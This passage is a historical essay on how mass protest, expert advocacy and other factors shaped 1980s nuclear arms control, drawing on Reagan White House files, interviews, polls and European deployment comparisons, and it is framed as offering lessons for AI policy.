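# Mass Protest, Expert Advocacy and Nuclear Restraint, with Lessons for AI

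## The 1980s campaigns, the treaties and the rival explanations

In December 1979 NATO, the American-led military alliance, decided to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Eight years later the US president, Ronald Reagan, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy those missiles and their Soviet counterparts. In 1991 the two countries also agreed to cut their long-range arsenals. During this period millions of people marched against nuclear weapons in Western Europe and the United States, while scientists, physicians and former officials pressed governments for arms control, mostly by quieter means.

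Historians still disagree about what produced the treaties. Some credit mass protest, meaning organised public pressure by large numbers of people through marches, petitions, referendums or voting drives. Others credit expert advocacy, meaning efforts by scientists, physicians, former officials and analysts to change policy through their knowledge and access to decision-makers. A third group thinks both mattered little compared with American military strength or the convictions of the two leaders. The debate has attracted new interest since artificial intelligence (AI) became a political issue, because people who want governments to restrain AI have to decide how to divide their effort between mass protest and expert advocacy.

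### From NATO's missile decision to START

The Soviet missiles in dispute were SS-20s, mobile weapons that could reach Western European capitals from Soviet territory. NATO planned to deploy American cruise and Pershing II missiles in response, and offered talks in the meantime. Both sides' weapons became known as the Euromissiles. Relations between the superpowers were already worsening. SALT II, a 1979 treaty that set ceilings on long-range weapons, was in trouble in the US Senate, and President Jimmy Carter stopped seeking its approval after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

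| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1979 | NATO decides to deploy 572 new American missiles from 1983 and to offer talks |
| April 1980 | American peace groups publish the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" |
| November 1981 | Reagan offers the zero option (no new NATO missiles if the Soviet Union scraps its own); talks on the Euromissiles open |
| June 1982 | Huge crowds rally in New York; START, the talks on long-range weapons, opens |
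| March 1983 | Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme for a defence against missiles |
| November 1983 | NATO's first new missiles arrive in Europe; Soviet negotiators walk out |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| January 1986 | Gorbachev proposes abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev come close to agreeing on abolition at Reykjavik, Iceland |
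| December 1987 | They sign the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| July 1991 | Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush sign the START treaty |

The INF Treaty eliminated the whole class of ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and introduced new kinds of verification, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). It lasted until the United States withdrew in August 2019. Many American officials had treated Gorbachev's 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons as propaganda, but declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that Reagan welcomed it.

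### Forsberg and the "Call"

The American movement took its demand from a defence analyst, Randall Forsberg. In 1968 she took a temporary job as a typist at a new peace research institute in Stockholm, where she was living. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (1987), she said she could not believe what she was typing: the facts about armaments were all in the public domain, and no negotiator was seriously trying to reverse the build-up. Arms Control Today's *In Memoriam* recounts that she rose to editor and researcher, began a doctorate in arms control at MIT in 1974, and in 1980 founded her own think tank, the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies. She had decided early on to stay out of government, learn as much as the people in it knew, and "turn my expertise outward instead of inward".

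Forsberg also developed a taste for the middle position in Stockholm. According to *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign, she learned there that talks on a nuclear test ban had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three. She wondered why the two sides hadn't settled on five.

By 1979 Forsberg thought the peace groups were weakening themselves by pursuing different demands. Wittner explains in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that these ranged from stopping one particular weapon to complete disarmament, and that several of the larger groups wanted the United States to halt production on its own. That December, in a ten-minute speech to about 600 activists, Forsberg asked them to unite behind one bilateral demand. She thought that proposals binding only the American side put people off and that neither small nor utopian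 demands stirred them, so the goal had to be bigger than one weapons system and smaller than disarmament. She also thought that talk of nuclear war left people in despair unless it came with a concrete first step they could work for. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," she told Time in 1982 for *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

Polling suggests that she had judged public opinion correctly. In one survey that *Calling to Halt* cites, 72% supported a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed when respondents were asked to suppose that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage.

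Forsberg's institute and three religious and pacifist groups published the four-page "Call" in April 1980. It proposed "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Reductions would follow the freeze. Forsberg estimated that the United States and the Soviet Union together had about 50,000 nuclear weapons and planned to build 20,000 more.

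Forsberg had a fairly detailed scheme behind the plain wording. According to *The Nuclear Freeze*, a 1985 National Academies chapter, she wanted to end the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, the testing and assembly of warheads, and the testing, production and deployment of all missiles built to deliver them. Each side could maintain and replace what it already had. She was prepared to leave out aircraft able to carry either nuclear or conventional bombs if limits on them proved too hard to verify. Otherwise she wanted a complete halt, partly because, as she argued in her Scientific American article *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, it would be easier to check by satellite and on-site inspection. Presumably any new missile an inspector found would then be a breach, with no need to count missiles against a ceiling.

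The United States had already proposed a partial freeze in 1964, but the Soviet Union rejected it because it would have locked in Soviet inferiority. The US Senate also asked for one in 1970. Forsberg turned the idea into a proposal that town meetings could vote on.

### The ballots and the rally of 12 June 1982

The campaign for the first popular vote began without her. Randy Kehler, an organiser at a community peace centre in western Massachusetts, had come across the same idea in an amendment that Senator Mark Hatfield proposed to SALT II. He could imagine putting the proposal to a neighbour. He started a ballot drive in January 1980, three months before the "Call" appeared, he recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randy Kehler, 1987* (1987). In November, voters in three state Senate districts approved the proposal by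 59% to 41%, though Kehler later remembered the margin as two to one. Reagan carried the same districts in the presidential election, as Cortright points out in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (2022), so many people must have voted for both Reagan and the proposal.

Kehler telephoned news desks until three in the morning, but almost none were interested. Activists elsewhere noticed, and in March 1981 they met in Washington to found a national campaign. They deliberately put its headquarters in St Louis, away from the East Coast peace groups. A year later 159 of Vermont's 180 town meetings backed a freeze, and Hatfield and Senator Edward Kennedy took the proposal to Congress. Kehler attributed the sudden growth to careless talk from Reagan's officials about limited nuclear war, pictures of huge demonstrations in Europe, and press coverage after the Vermont votes. Forsberg agreed that Reagan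 had strengthened the movement but insisted that it would have existed under Carter too.

On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations special session on disarmament, demonstrators marched from the UN to Central Park in New York. Weigel's *A Long March* puts the crowd at 500,000 to a million, and many accounts give 750,000. Several histories call it the largest political demonstration in the United States up to that time. Kehler noted that it was not purely a freeze event, although freeze banners were everywhere.

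That autumn about a third of the American electorate could vote on a freeze. Wittner counts ballots in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. The freeze won in every state but Arizona and in all but three of the localities. The National Academies give a lower total of 25 wins out of 28, presumably from a narrower count. By Arms Control Today's figures, 18 million people voted on the question and about 10.8 million (60%) voted yes. California passed it by only 52% to 48%, even after a wealthy backer had persuaded the organisers to stress verification and drop a clause moving weapons money to social spending.

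Most of these votes were advisory. The day after the November ballots, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982). It argued that many people had used the ballot to express a general hope of lifting the nuclear threat, that the Soviet Union was ahead, and that a freeze would be hard or impossible to verify. The point about hope has some force. Kehler himself came to distinguish between what people tell a pollster they prefer and what they will act to promote, though he thought support for the freeze was much firmer than support for SDI.

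The campaign had backing well beyond the peace groups. The National Council of Churches, most of the large Protestant denominations and the Synagogue Council of America endorsed it. So did 25 national labour unions and the union federation AFL-CIO, along with associations of nurses, paediatricians, school administrators and mayors. By November 1983 it had the support of more than 370 city councils and of one or both houses in 23 state legislatures. Wittner includes the Roman Catholic Church among the supporters but, as Cortright points out, the American bishops never explicitly endorsed the freeze. Their 1983 pastoral letter did call for bilateral agreements to halt testing, production and deployment. But movement leaders privately thought their support was "a mile wide and an inch deep", according to *Calling to Halt*.

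### Experts inside and outside the movement

Scientists, doctors and former officials worked for arms control in these years. Physicists in the Union of Concerned Scientists, among them the Nobel laureate Hans Bethe and the weapons scientist Richard Garwin, published technical critiques of SDI. Physicians for Social Responsibility told audiences what a nuclear explosion would do to a city, and American and Soviet doctors together founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Any verifiable test ban depended on telling underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, and seismologists studied how reliably instruments could do this. Former officials gave the movement standing by endorsing the "Call". George Kennan, who had helped to design America's Cold War policy, endorsed it early on, and so did the former defense secretary Clark Clifford and the former CIA director William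 Colby.

Many of these people also belonged to the movement. *How We Ended the Cold War*, a 1999 essay in The Nation, describes a division of labour in which physicians and scientists did the technical work and raised the alarm, while a frightened public gave their warnings political weight. The presidential aide Morton Blackwell also saw little separation between the scientists and the movement. In *Veterans Day "Teach-Ins on Arms Control Beyond the Freeze"*, written on 10 November 1982, he reported that the Union of Concerned Scientists was the main sponsor of events on 375 campuses and at 125 other places the next day. He described them as the opening of the freeze movement's next phase.

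Other specialists rejected the freeze. The National Academies record that supporters of the SALT treaties were divided. Some thought a freeze would take years to negotiate and would distract from SALT II, which was ready for ratification. Others shared those doubts but endorsed the freeze to push Reagan to resume negotiations. Forsberg later blamed traditional arms-control experts for advising the Democrats against making the arms race a real issue in the 1984 election. She herself moved between activism and expert advising, briefing President Bush in 1989 and joining an arms-control advisory board under President Bill Clinton in 1995. Anyone comparing protesters with experts has to decide which group she belongs in, and that choice affects the result.

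### Four explanations

Those who credit protest argue that public pressure made Reagan's early nuclear policy too politically damaging at home and helped shape Gorbachev's thinking. The historian Lawrence Wittner is the main advocate of this view, and David Cortright, who led the disarmament group SANE in the 1980s, argues something similar.

Those who credit experts argue that specialists developed the ideas behind arms control and brought them to officials in Washington and Moscow until governments adopted them. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argues this about American analysts, whom he describes as an epistemic community (a network of specialists who share beliefs about a technical problem and bring them into government). Matthew Evangelista argues it about scientists and physicians who worked across the Cold War divide.

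Peace through strength is the view that American military build-up and firmness led the Soviet Union to agree to arms cuts. Bush claimed in 1992 that "it worked". Wittner quotes him in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* and names the historian John Lewis Gaddis among those who hold this view.

The remaining explanation is the leaders' own convictions. Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and he found a partner in Gorbachev, who wanted much the same. The historian Melvyn Leffler defends this explanation in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), arguing that Reagan's abolitionism and readiness to engage mattered more than the build-up.

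These accounts overlap more than their defenders sometimes suggest. According to the historian Stephan Kieninger, George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, believed that the path to the INF Treaty had to begin with a build-up, but also that strength and diplomacy went together. Wittner's account depends on Gorbachev as much as Leffler's does; Wittner thinks that Gorbachev took many of his ideas from Western campaigners. The causes also influenced one another. If Kehler is right that Reagan's rhetoric and new weapons swelled the freeze campaign, the build-up produced some of the protest. Forsberg believed that the protest led the administration to propose SDI, because nothing else it tried had slowed the movement.

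The real disagreements are narrower. The peace-through-strength explanation holds only if Soviet leaders gave way because of American arms. Gorbachev and two of his senior colleagues have denied that American might overawed them, though pride gave them reason to say so. Anyone who credits Reagan's convictions has to explain why they produced results in 1987 and not in 1982. Those who credit protest or expertise have to make a case for what officials would have done without the protesters or the specialists.

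### Five outcomes that count as restraint

Part of the quarrel is about what needs explaining. "Nuclear restraint" can mean any of five things:

- softer official language, as when leaders stop talking about winning a nuclear war;
- the opening of talks, whatever comes of them;
- cuts or delays to a weapons programme, with or without a treaty;
- a signed treaty;
- weapons destroyed.

Changes in rhetoric, arms talks, treaties, ratification and weapons cuts came at different times in the 1980s, and one could happen without the next. Reagan was saying by April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won. The START talks opened that June but produced no treaty for nine years. The Euromissile talks collapsed after two years. SALT II was signed but never ratified. By Cortright's account, a five-year lobbying campaign helped cut the planned number of MX missiles, a large new American model, from 200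 to 50 without a treaty.

Whether protest or expertise "did more" depends on which outcome is being explained. Mass protest can plausibly make a president speak more carefully within weeks, but it cannot draft an inspection protocol. Specialists may be indispensable in writing a treaty but have little influence over whether a government wants one. Military pressure might explain why the Soviet Union bargained over its SS-20s, but it doesn't explain why the United States bought fewer MX missiles. Two people may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether protest worked, because one is thinking of the speeches of 1982 and the other of the missiles that reached Europe in 1983.

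The movement did poorly by the standard of its own demand. Congress never passed the original freeze resolution, the House of Representatives adopted only a diluted, non-binding version in 1983, and the two governments never negotiated a freeze. The INF Treaty they later signed eliminated a class of missiles, whereas a freeze in 1982 would, on its own, have kept NATO's new missiles out of Europe and left the SS-20s in place. Wittner nevertheless writes that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s, since both countries had by then stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. This is generous, because the United States kept fitting submarines with new Trident II missiles through the 1990s. Forsberg was harder on her own campaign, saying in 1987 that the freeze had "worked as a movement" but that local groups were still asking why it had not ended the arms race.

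## What American records and officials say about protest

In February and March 1982 supporters of the freeze introduced resolutions in both houses of Congress, and within weeks senior White House staff were writing to one another about how to respond. Researchers can now read many of these papers at Reagan's presidential library, and several officials have given interviews. The papers have a great advantage over the interviews because the staff who wrote them did not know how the decade would end.

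According to *The SDI* (Santese 2023), a study of Reagan's missile-defence plan and the American movement, until the end of 1981 the administration worried more about demonstrations in Europe than about its critics at home. The freeze resolutions changed that by getting the freeze into the national newspapers and raising the possibility that Congress would cut funding for Reagan's new weapons.

### The White House group

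William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, organised the response. On 22 April 1982 he sent a four-page memo to the three aides who ran the White House, James Baker, Edwin Meese and Michael Deaver. The memo is in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021), a digitised folder of White House papers. Clark thought the anti-nuclear movement might be "the most important national security opportunity and challenge of this Administration". He wanted to persuade frightened people that the president's policies were the best way to prevent nuclear war, without making enemies of the doctors, bishops and small-town mayors who had joined the movement. His plan for the next six months included speeches, television appearances, meetings with some of the activists and a new proposal for START.

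Clark seems to have taken much of this from an unsigned draft in the same folder. Both papers recommend a single adviser who would report directly to Reagan and lead a committee of senior officials, which in the draft includes the deputy heads of the FBI and the CIA. The draft's tone is more alarmed than Clark's. It predicts that a growing movement could drive down defence budgets and limit the president's control of nuclear weapons, and that the Western alliance "could collapse".

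On 26 April Clark called senior officials to a meeting in the White House Situation Room on 28 April. He wrote to the State Department, the Defense Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the government's overseas information agency, and gave them a day to prepare. The State Department had to explain how nuclear weapons had helped keep the peace. The Defense Department had to say which superpower had made "massive additions" to its arsenal in the previous ten years. White House staff were to list private organisations that could help, and to plan the approach to the press.

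This was the start of what Santese calls the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. According to Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, Baker chose David Gergen, the communications director, to run publicity and Robert McFarlane, Clark's deputy, to run policy. A month later Gergen told Baker about a "Public Affairs Group on Nuclear Issues" that he and McFarlane chaired. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a paper based on the White House files, describes this as an "anti-freeze" group. It may have been the Information Policy Group under another name.

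McFarlane later told Wittner that the group's members came from the CIA, the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the information agency. He said he sent them and their deputies to the country's 14 biggest media markets and told each to make at least four appearances within thirty days. In every city they had to speak to students and a civic group, and appear on drive-time radio and another talk show. McFarlane thought the campaign lasted until late spring 1983, though the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze* guide lists files on the subject up to March 1984.

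After the House voted on the freeze in August 1982, the group turned to the states about to vote on it. Elizabeth Dole, who ran the White House office for dealing with outside organisations, created a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort". Maar found that officials telephoned and wrote to the governor, sent speakers and placed articles in newspapers. Wittner points out that the administration denied at the time that the campaign existed. The campaign made little difference, since the freeze won almost everywhere it was on the ballot.

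Other staff wrote about tactics. Red Cavaney, who worked in Dole's office, told Deaver on 16 April that it would be very hard to "totally neutralize" the movement and advised against deriding people whose objections were moral. He expected big demonstrations that summer, partly because of high unemployment and hot weather. James Cicconi, an assistant to Baker, wanted Reagan to adopt "freeze language" to "win the propaganda battle". An anonymous memo from December suggested using abortion to divide the Catholic bishops. Cavaney also assumed almost all evangelical Christians would side with the administration, but pollsters found in 1983 that they favoured the freeze by about three to one.

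Maar writes that Clark wanted to hide the White House's interest in the activists from them, but this is almost certainly a misreading. Clark's memo contains the words "should be be kept secret", where the second "be" looks like a slip and the intended wording was almost certainly "should not be". In the same paragraph, Clark recommends making the effort known "without fanfare", so that a leak would not make the White House look secretive. Maar's title could also mislead readers. It uses the phrase "a force to be reckoned with", which a member of Dole's staff applied to Ground Zero, a group that organised public education on nuclear war and took no position on the freeze. Ground Zero's founder, Roger Molander, had worked on nuclear weapons for the National Security Council under three presidents.

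The folder also shows how the White House received experts who used their access. On 3 April McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, wrote to Reagan, enclosing an advance copy of a Foreign Affairs article that Clark had agreed to pass on. In the article, they joined George Kennan and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the first SALT agreement, in asking NATO to study giving up its threat to use nuclear weapons first. An unsigned White House rebuttal runs to 12 pages. Its author disputed the military argument at length, then objected that the four men had appealed to citizens instead of governments, and saw in this "an undertone of appeal to anarchy". The four men's standing won their article a close reading, but NATO did not change its policy.

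### What officials remembered

Wittner interviewed several of Reagan's officials while writing a history of the disarmament movement. He interviewed McFarlane on 21 July 1999. In the Boston Review, he describes the other interviews only as recent and omits the individual citations to save space. The table also includes two statements that Wittner took from books.

| Official | Post | Date of statement | What he said |
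|---|---|---|---|
| Robert McFarlane | Deputy national security adviser, promoted in 1983 | Interview, 21 July 1999 | The freeze could undermine support in Congress for new nuclear weapons and affect the 1984 election |
| Thomas Graham | Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Interview, no date given | The administration saw the freeze as "a real threat" |
| Kenneth Adelman | Director of the same agency from 1983 | Interview, no date given | West European governments were "scared to death" of their publics |
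| Caspar Weinberger | Secretary of defense | Interview, no date given | As demonstrations multiplied, more allied defence ministers pressed for a missile agreement |
| Richard Wirthlin | Reagan's campaign strategist | Interview, no date given | Fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability" in 1984 |
| Jack Matlock | Soviet specialist on the National Security Council | Interview, no date given | Arms control was where the public's attention was |
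| David Gergen | White House communications director | In a 1998 book by Jeffrey Knopf | Many colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defence programme |
| George Shultz | Secretary of state from July 1982 | Memoir, 1993 | The political climate prevented the United States from keeping pace in land-based missiles |

These men had little reason to exaggerate the freeze movement's influence. A former Reagan official who wanted to defend peace through strength would have found it easier to say that the marches made no difference. However, McFarlane was describing work he had led, and calling it "a huge effort" reflected well on him. He was also speaking 17 years later, to a historian who sympathised with the movement.

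The memos confirm the main part of McFarlane's story, an interagency campaign that began in the spring of 1982, but some details differ. His account leaves out the arms-control agency, which Clark invited, and includes the CIA and the Joint Chiefs, though Clark's memo of 26 April was not addressed to them. Peterson doubts that the campaign was as effective as it sounds, writing that the White House did not successfully carry out Clark's plan before the November elections.

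The officials feared losing votes, money from Congress or the support of allies. None of these statements describes anyone changing his mind about nuclear weapons because of a march. If protest affected policy, it probably did so by making the existing policy politically harder to pursue.

### Reagan's change of language

In October 1981 Reagan said publicly that a nuclear war might remain limited to Europe. By the following spring he sounded different. On 31 March 1982, at his first evening press conference, he told reporters that "everybody would be a loser" in a nuclear war. Anxious aides had urged him to take the initiative on the issue, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. In a radio address on 17 April he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you."

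The radio address aired the day before Ground Zero week, when Molander's group held teach-ins, vigils and film showings in some 650 communities. In a memo of 22 April, Clark called the address "perfectly timed" because it had presented Reagan's views at the start of the week rather than in reaction to it. He wanted other officials to repeat its theme.

Reagan said similar things to the West German parliament in June. The director of the information agency reported afterwards that the most compelling part of the "new Reagan image" was his understanding of the peace movement's fears. Some conservatives were dismayed. Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative campaign group, complained in July that the peace movement had co-opted the administration instead of the other way round.

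Reagan's conversion was incomplete. At the same press conference in March, he claimed that the Soviet Union had a margin of nuclear superiority that a freeze would make permanent. In a clip from 4 October, included in the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, he said that the sincere and honest people who want peace were not the ones behind the movement. In November he said that foreign agents had helped to start it. The unsigned draft had warned that spring against making such accusations without good evidence, predicting that a "witch hunt" would almost certainly fail. The FBI had no such evidence. Its report, which the government declassified in March 1983, found that the Soviet Union did not control the movement. That month Reagan gave his "evil empire" speech, in which he asked evangelical Christians to oppose the freeze.

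Reagan may well have believed his gentler words. In 1945, as Peterson notes, he had belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons and put atomic energy under international control. But he had held these views for decades, so they can't explain why he began to express them so prominently in the spring of 1982. Political pressure explains the press conference, the radio address and Clark's comments much better. By November 1985, the sentence about nuclear war had become part of diplomacy between the two governments, and Reagan and Gorbachev repeated it in a joint statement.

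### The announcement of START

Clark warned his colleagues that people at home and abroad would be cynical about a "peace offensive" without new proposals. In his memo, he recommended that Reagan hint in a May speech at an initiative on long-range weapons, then go on television to present it and suggest a date for talks. He hoped this would win public support "from June to November", the month of the congressional elections.

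Reagan presented his proposal on 9 May at Eureka College in Illinois, and the talks opened in June. Santese argues that he was speaking to worried Americans, to members of Congress considering their own arms-control resolutions, and to allied governments under pressure at home. In her view, these pressures made him announce his position before he had completed the build-up he thought should come first.

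The timing partly supports Santese. Reagan had promised strategic talks in November 1981, when the administration was still mainly concerned with Europe. At the end of March 1982, according to a New York Times report in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement*, he hoped they could begin that summer, depending partly on events in Poland, where the communist government had imposed martial law. Santese herself cites an arms-control agency memo of 27 March about the decision on "starting START", a month before Clark's group first met. Public pressure probably brought the announcement forward and made it more prominent, but it is harder to argue that there would have been no talks without it.

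Opening talks did not mean that the administration was ready to compromise, either. Its proposal called for deep cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was ahead. Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who writes that most observers saw it as an attempt to produce a stalemate. The journalist Strobe Talbott suggested that "STALL" would be a better name for the talks.

### Polls and the House votes

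Americans liked the idea of a freeze before most of them had heard of the campaign. In June 1981, Gallup found that 72% would favour an agreement with the Soviet Union to build no more nuclear weapons. In March 1982, 43% of respondents in a Newsweek poll were still unaware of the campaign. An NBC/Associated Press poll that April found 74% support for a freeze by both sides. Wittner's average of five polls from 1983 was 72% in favour and 20% against, almost the same as in six polls from 1982. The questions varied, but the campaign doesn't seem to have converted many people.

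The campaign succeeded in making Congress vote on something most people already wanted. Peterson thinks this support was wide but not necessarily deep. In the NBC poll, 56% had no opinion yet on Reagan's disarmament policies, so the White House still had many people to persuade.

Representative Edward Markey introduced a freeze resolution in the House in February 1982, and Senators Kennedy and Hatfield followed on 10 March. The congressional version asked the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, which was weaker than the immediate halt Forsberg had proposed in her "Call". A House committee approved a freeze resolution on 23 June, eleven days after the rally in New York. The administration lobbied hard against it, and on 5 August the full House debated it for nine hours and rejected it by 204 votes to 202.

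The Democrats gained 26 House seats in November. The freeze may have helped in some districts, but unemployment was at 10.8% by the end of the year, and a party in power would expect to lose seats in such a recession. When the new House took up the freeze in March 1983, opponents delayed it. A letter of 21 March in the Reagan Library congratulates the chairman of the Counter Freeze Committee, a private lobbying group, on having stopped the movement "in its tracks", but early in May the House adopted a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

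Supporters had won over a large majority of the House in nine months, but the resolution had no legal force. By the end of May, both houses had voted to fund the MX missile, and that autumn the Republican-controlled Senate rejected the resolution. Maar concludes that many members agreed with the idea of the freeze but were not committed to it. They risked little by voting for the resolution, and doing so may have made it easier to vote for the missile.

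### The fight over the MX

With the MX missile, Congress had a chance to stop an actual weapon. Each missile carried ten warheads, and nobody had found a good place to put it because planners feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy missiles in ordinary silos. Carter had wanted to move the missiles among many shelters. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed "dense pack", in which the silos would stand so close together that the first Soviet warheads to explode would disable the ones that followed.

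In December 1982 the House voted 245 to 176 to remove the money for producing the first five MX missiles. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapon, and they credited the freeze movement with inspiring the rebellion. They also pointed out that Congress was withholding the money until the administration produced an adequate basing plan, and had not cancelled the MX.

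A member of Congress could vote against the MX missile in 1982 without caring much about the freeze. Three of the five Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked dense pack. Reagan was also asking for defence spending to rise by 9.1% a year while he cut 83 social programmes, and Peterson thinks this did much to turn people against the build-up during the recession. The freeze movement made voting against the missile safer, and its supporters did much of the lobbying, but it is impossible to say how many votes it changed.

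Reagan then appointed a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general. In April 1983 it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, developing a smaller missile with one warhead, and taking a more flexible approach to arms control. Several moderate Democrats, including Les Aspin and Albert Gore, agreed to support the MX in return for Reagan's assurances that he would follow all the recommendations. In October, at the urging of a group of senators, he added a "build-down" formula to the American position at START. It would require each side to retire more old warheads than the number of new ones it added. In 1985 Congress limited the number of MX missiles in silos to 50.

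McFarlane told Wittner that the administration needed political support to get money for weapons, and that to win this support it had to have "an arms control policy worthy of the name". Wittner lists the opening of START among the results of this bargain. But the talks opened before Congress refused the money, so the refusal could have led to them only if officials saw it coming. The later changes in the American position are better evidence of the bargain.

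Wittner, like Cortright, measures the cut in the MX program from the 200 missiles Carter had planned. Reagan had already reduced that number to 100 in 1981. Congress then cut it from 100 to 50, which was still a substantial reduction.

The shortage of MX missiles may have helped produce a treaty. At a conference in Princeton in 1993, Shultz said that the United States basically couldn't deploy new land-based missiles, and that he had always thought this a strong argument for pushing ahead with START. Frank Carlucci, who became defense secretary in 1987, agreed that the trouble over the MX had "tended to drive the arms control process". By their account, the administration wanted an agreement on long-range missiles partly because Congress had stopped it from building as many as it had planned, which doesn't fit well with the peace-through-strength explanation.

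### Alarm and policy

Maar and Peterson used many of the same files but reached different conclusions. Maar believes the movement forced a reluctant administration to reconsider arms control. Peterson believes the White House treated the freeze as a domestic political problem. Advisers discussed how to present Reagan as a peacemaker and how to separate religious voters from the movement's secular leaders, but they did not seriously consider a freeze. Reagan's diary entry for 12 June 1982 doesn't mention the rally in New York that day.

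Peterson also complains that Reagan's biographers and historians mostly ignore the freeze or mention it in passing, while former members of the movement have written much of its history. He respects Wittner's scholarship but thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit for ending the arms race and overlooks its failure to influence policy in Reagan's second term. Peterson makes some mistakes, such as putting Ground Zero week in June when Clark was writing in the middle of it in April. But his main complaint is fair, because an official can fear a movement and spend a year arguing against it without changing the policy.

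But his distinction between politics and policy is too sharp. Clark planned the START announcement to help win over the public, and the concessions over the MX were both arms-control policy and a way to get votes. The available papers may also overrepresent publicity, because many of the memos that Maar and Peterson quote came from people whose job was to deal with the public. When archivists processed Clark's folder in 2011, they withheld three items as classified, including a five-page paper on nuclear policy and a memo from Clark to Reagan. Until historians can read such papers, they should be careful about concluding that nobody in the White House discussed changing the policy.

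Pressure could also lead to results the protesters did not want. In July 1982 the physicist Edward Teller recommended missile defence to Reagan as "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of the freeze. Reagan announced SDI the following March, a week after the House began debating the freeze, and spoke of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Santese finds it plausible that Reagan was trying to win over the movement's supporters, and Peterson describes SDI as partly a response to the freeze. If they are right, the movement helped start a new military programme. Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984 and went on to ask about SDI.

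The American evidence that protest contributed to restraint is strongest for Reagan's softer language. It is fairly good for the timing of START and for the cut to the MX, although the basing problem and the recession also helped cause that cut. It is much weaker for the treaties. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*, concludes that modern nuclear arms control has resulted "primarily" from a worldwide citizens' campaign, but these files cannot prove that. His best support comes from Shultz, who warned Reagan after the 1984 election that Congress would not pay for important weapons without meaningful negotiations. Shultz also recalled that going back on the offer to eliminate the Euromissiles in 1987 would have been "political dynamite". Public opinion may well have made it hard for the administration to refuse once the Soviet Union accepted.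 But the agreement depended on that acceptance, which papers from the Reagan White House cannot explain.

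## Western Europe's missile dispute, country by country

NATO's plan depended on West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands agreeing to take the new missiles. All five were within range of the SS-20s, followed the same NATO timetable and had large peace movements by 1981, but they had very different governments. Comparing them is probably the closest we can get to an experiment on whether protest could stop the Euromissiles.

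The protests peaked in October 1983, a few weeks before the first missiles were due. The crowd figures below come from *After Exterminism*, an essay Bromley and Rosenberg wrote soon after the INF Treaty.

| Country | Protest in October 1983 | Government and its seats in the lower house | First missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | About 1 million, over many actions | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, 278 of 498 | November 1983 |
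| Britain | 400,000 | Conservatives alone, 397 of 650 | November 1983 |
| Italy | Over 200,000 in Rome | Five parties under a Socialist prime minister, 366 of 630 | In service by spring 1984 |
| Belgium | Over 200,000 in Brussels | Christian Democrats and liberals, 113 of 212 | March 1985 |
| Netherlands | Over 200,000 in The Hague | Christian Democrats and liberals, 81 of 150 | None arrived |

The West German total includes some people more than once, and other estimates of the crowd in The Hague are about 550,000. Relative to population, turnout was much higher in Belgium, the Netherlands and West Germany than in Britain or Italy. Yet West Germany took its missiles on time, so crowd size alone can't explain the differences in the last column. It mattered more whether the protesters had support inside the governing parties or only in the opposition.

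### West Germany, Britain and Italy

In West Germany the dispute helped to bring down a government, but its successor supported the missiles more firmly. Helmut Schmidt, the Social Democratic chancellor, had been a leading advocate of NATO's decision. Many in his party disliked it because they had built their reputations on détente, the easing of tension with the Soviet bloc. Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* reports that the peace movement reached far into the Social Democrats and their small coalition partner, the liberal Free Democrats. By 1983 more than four million West Germans had signed the Krefeld Appeal, a manifesto asking the government to withdraw its consent to the missiles.

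Schmidt's coalition collapsed in the autumn of 1982, partly over the missiles. Helmut Kohl, a Christian Democrat, replaced him and won an election in March 1983 after promising to carry out NATO's decision. Gassert argues in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* that most West Germans accepted Kohl's case that the SS-20 had given the Soviet Union an unfair advantage. On 22 November, after a 23-hour debate, Kohl's majority in parliament voted for deployment, and the first Pershing IIs arrived within hours.

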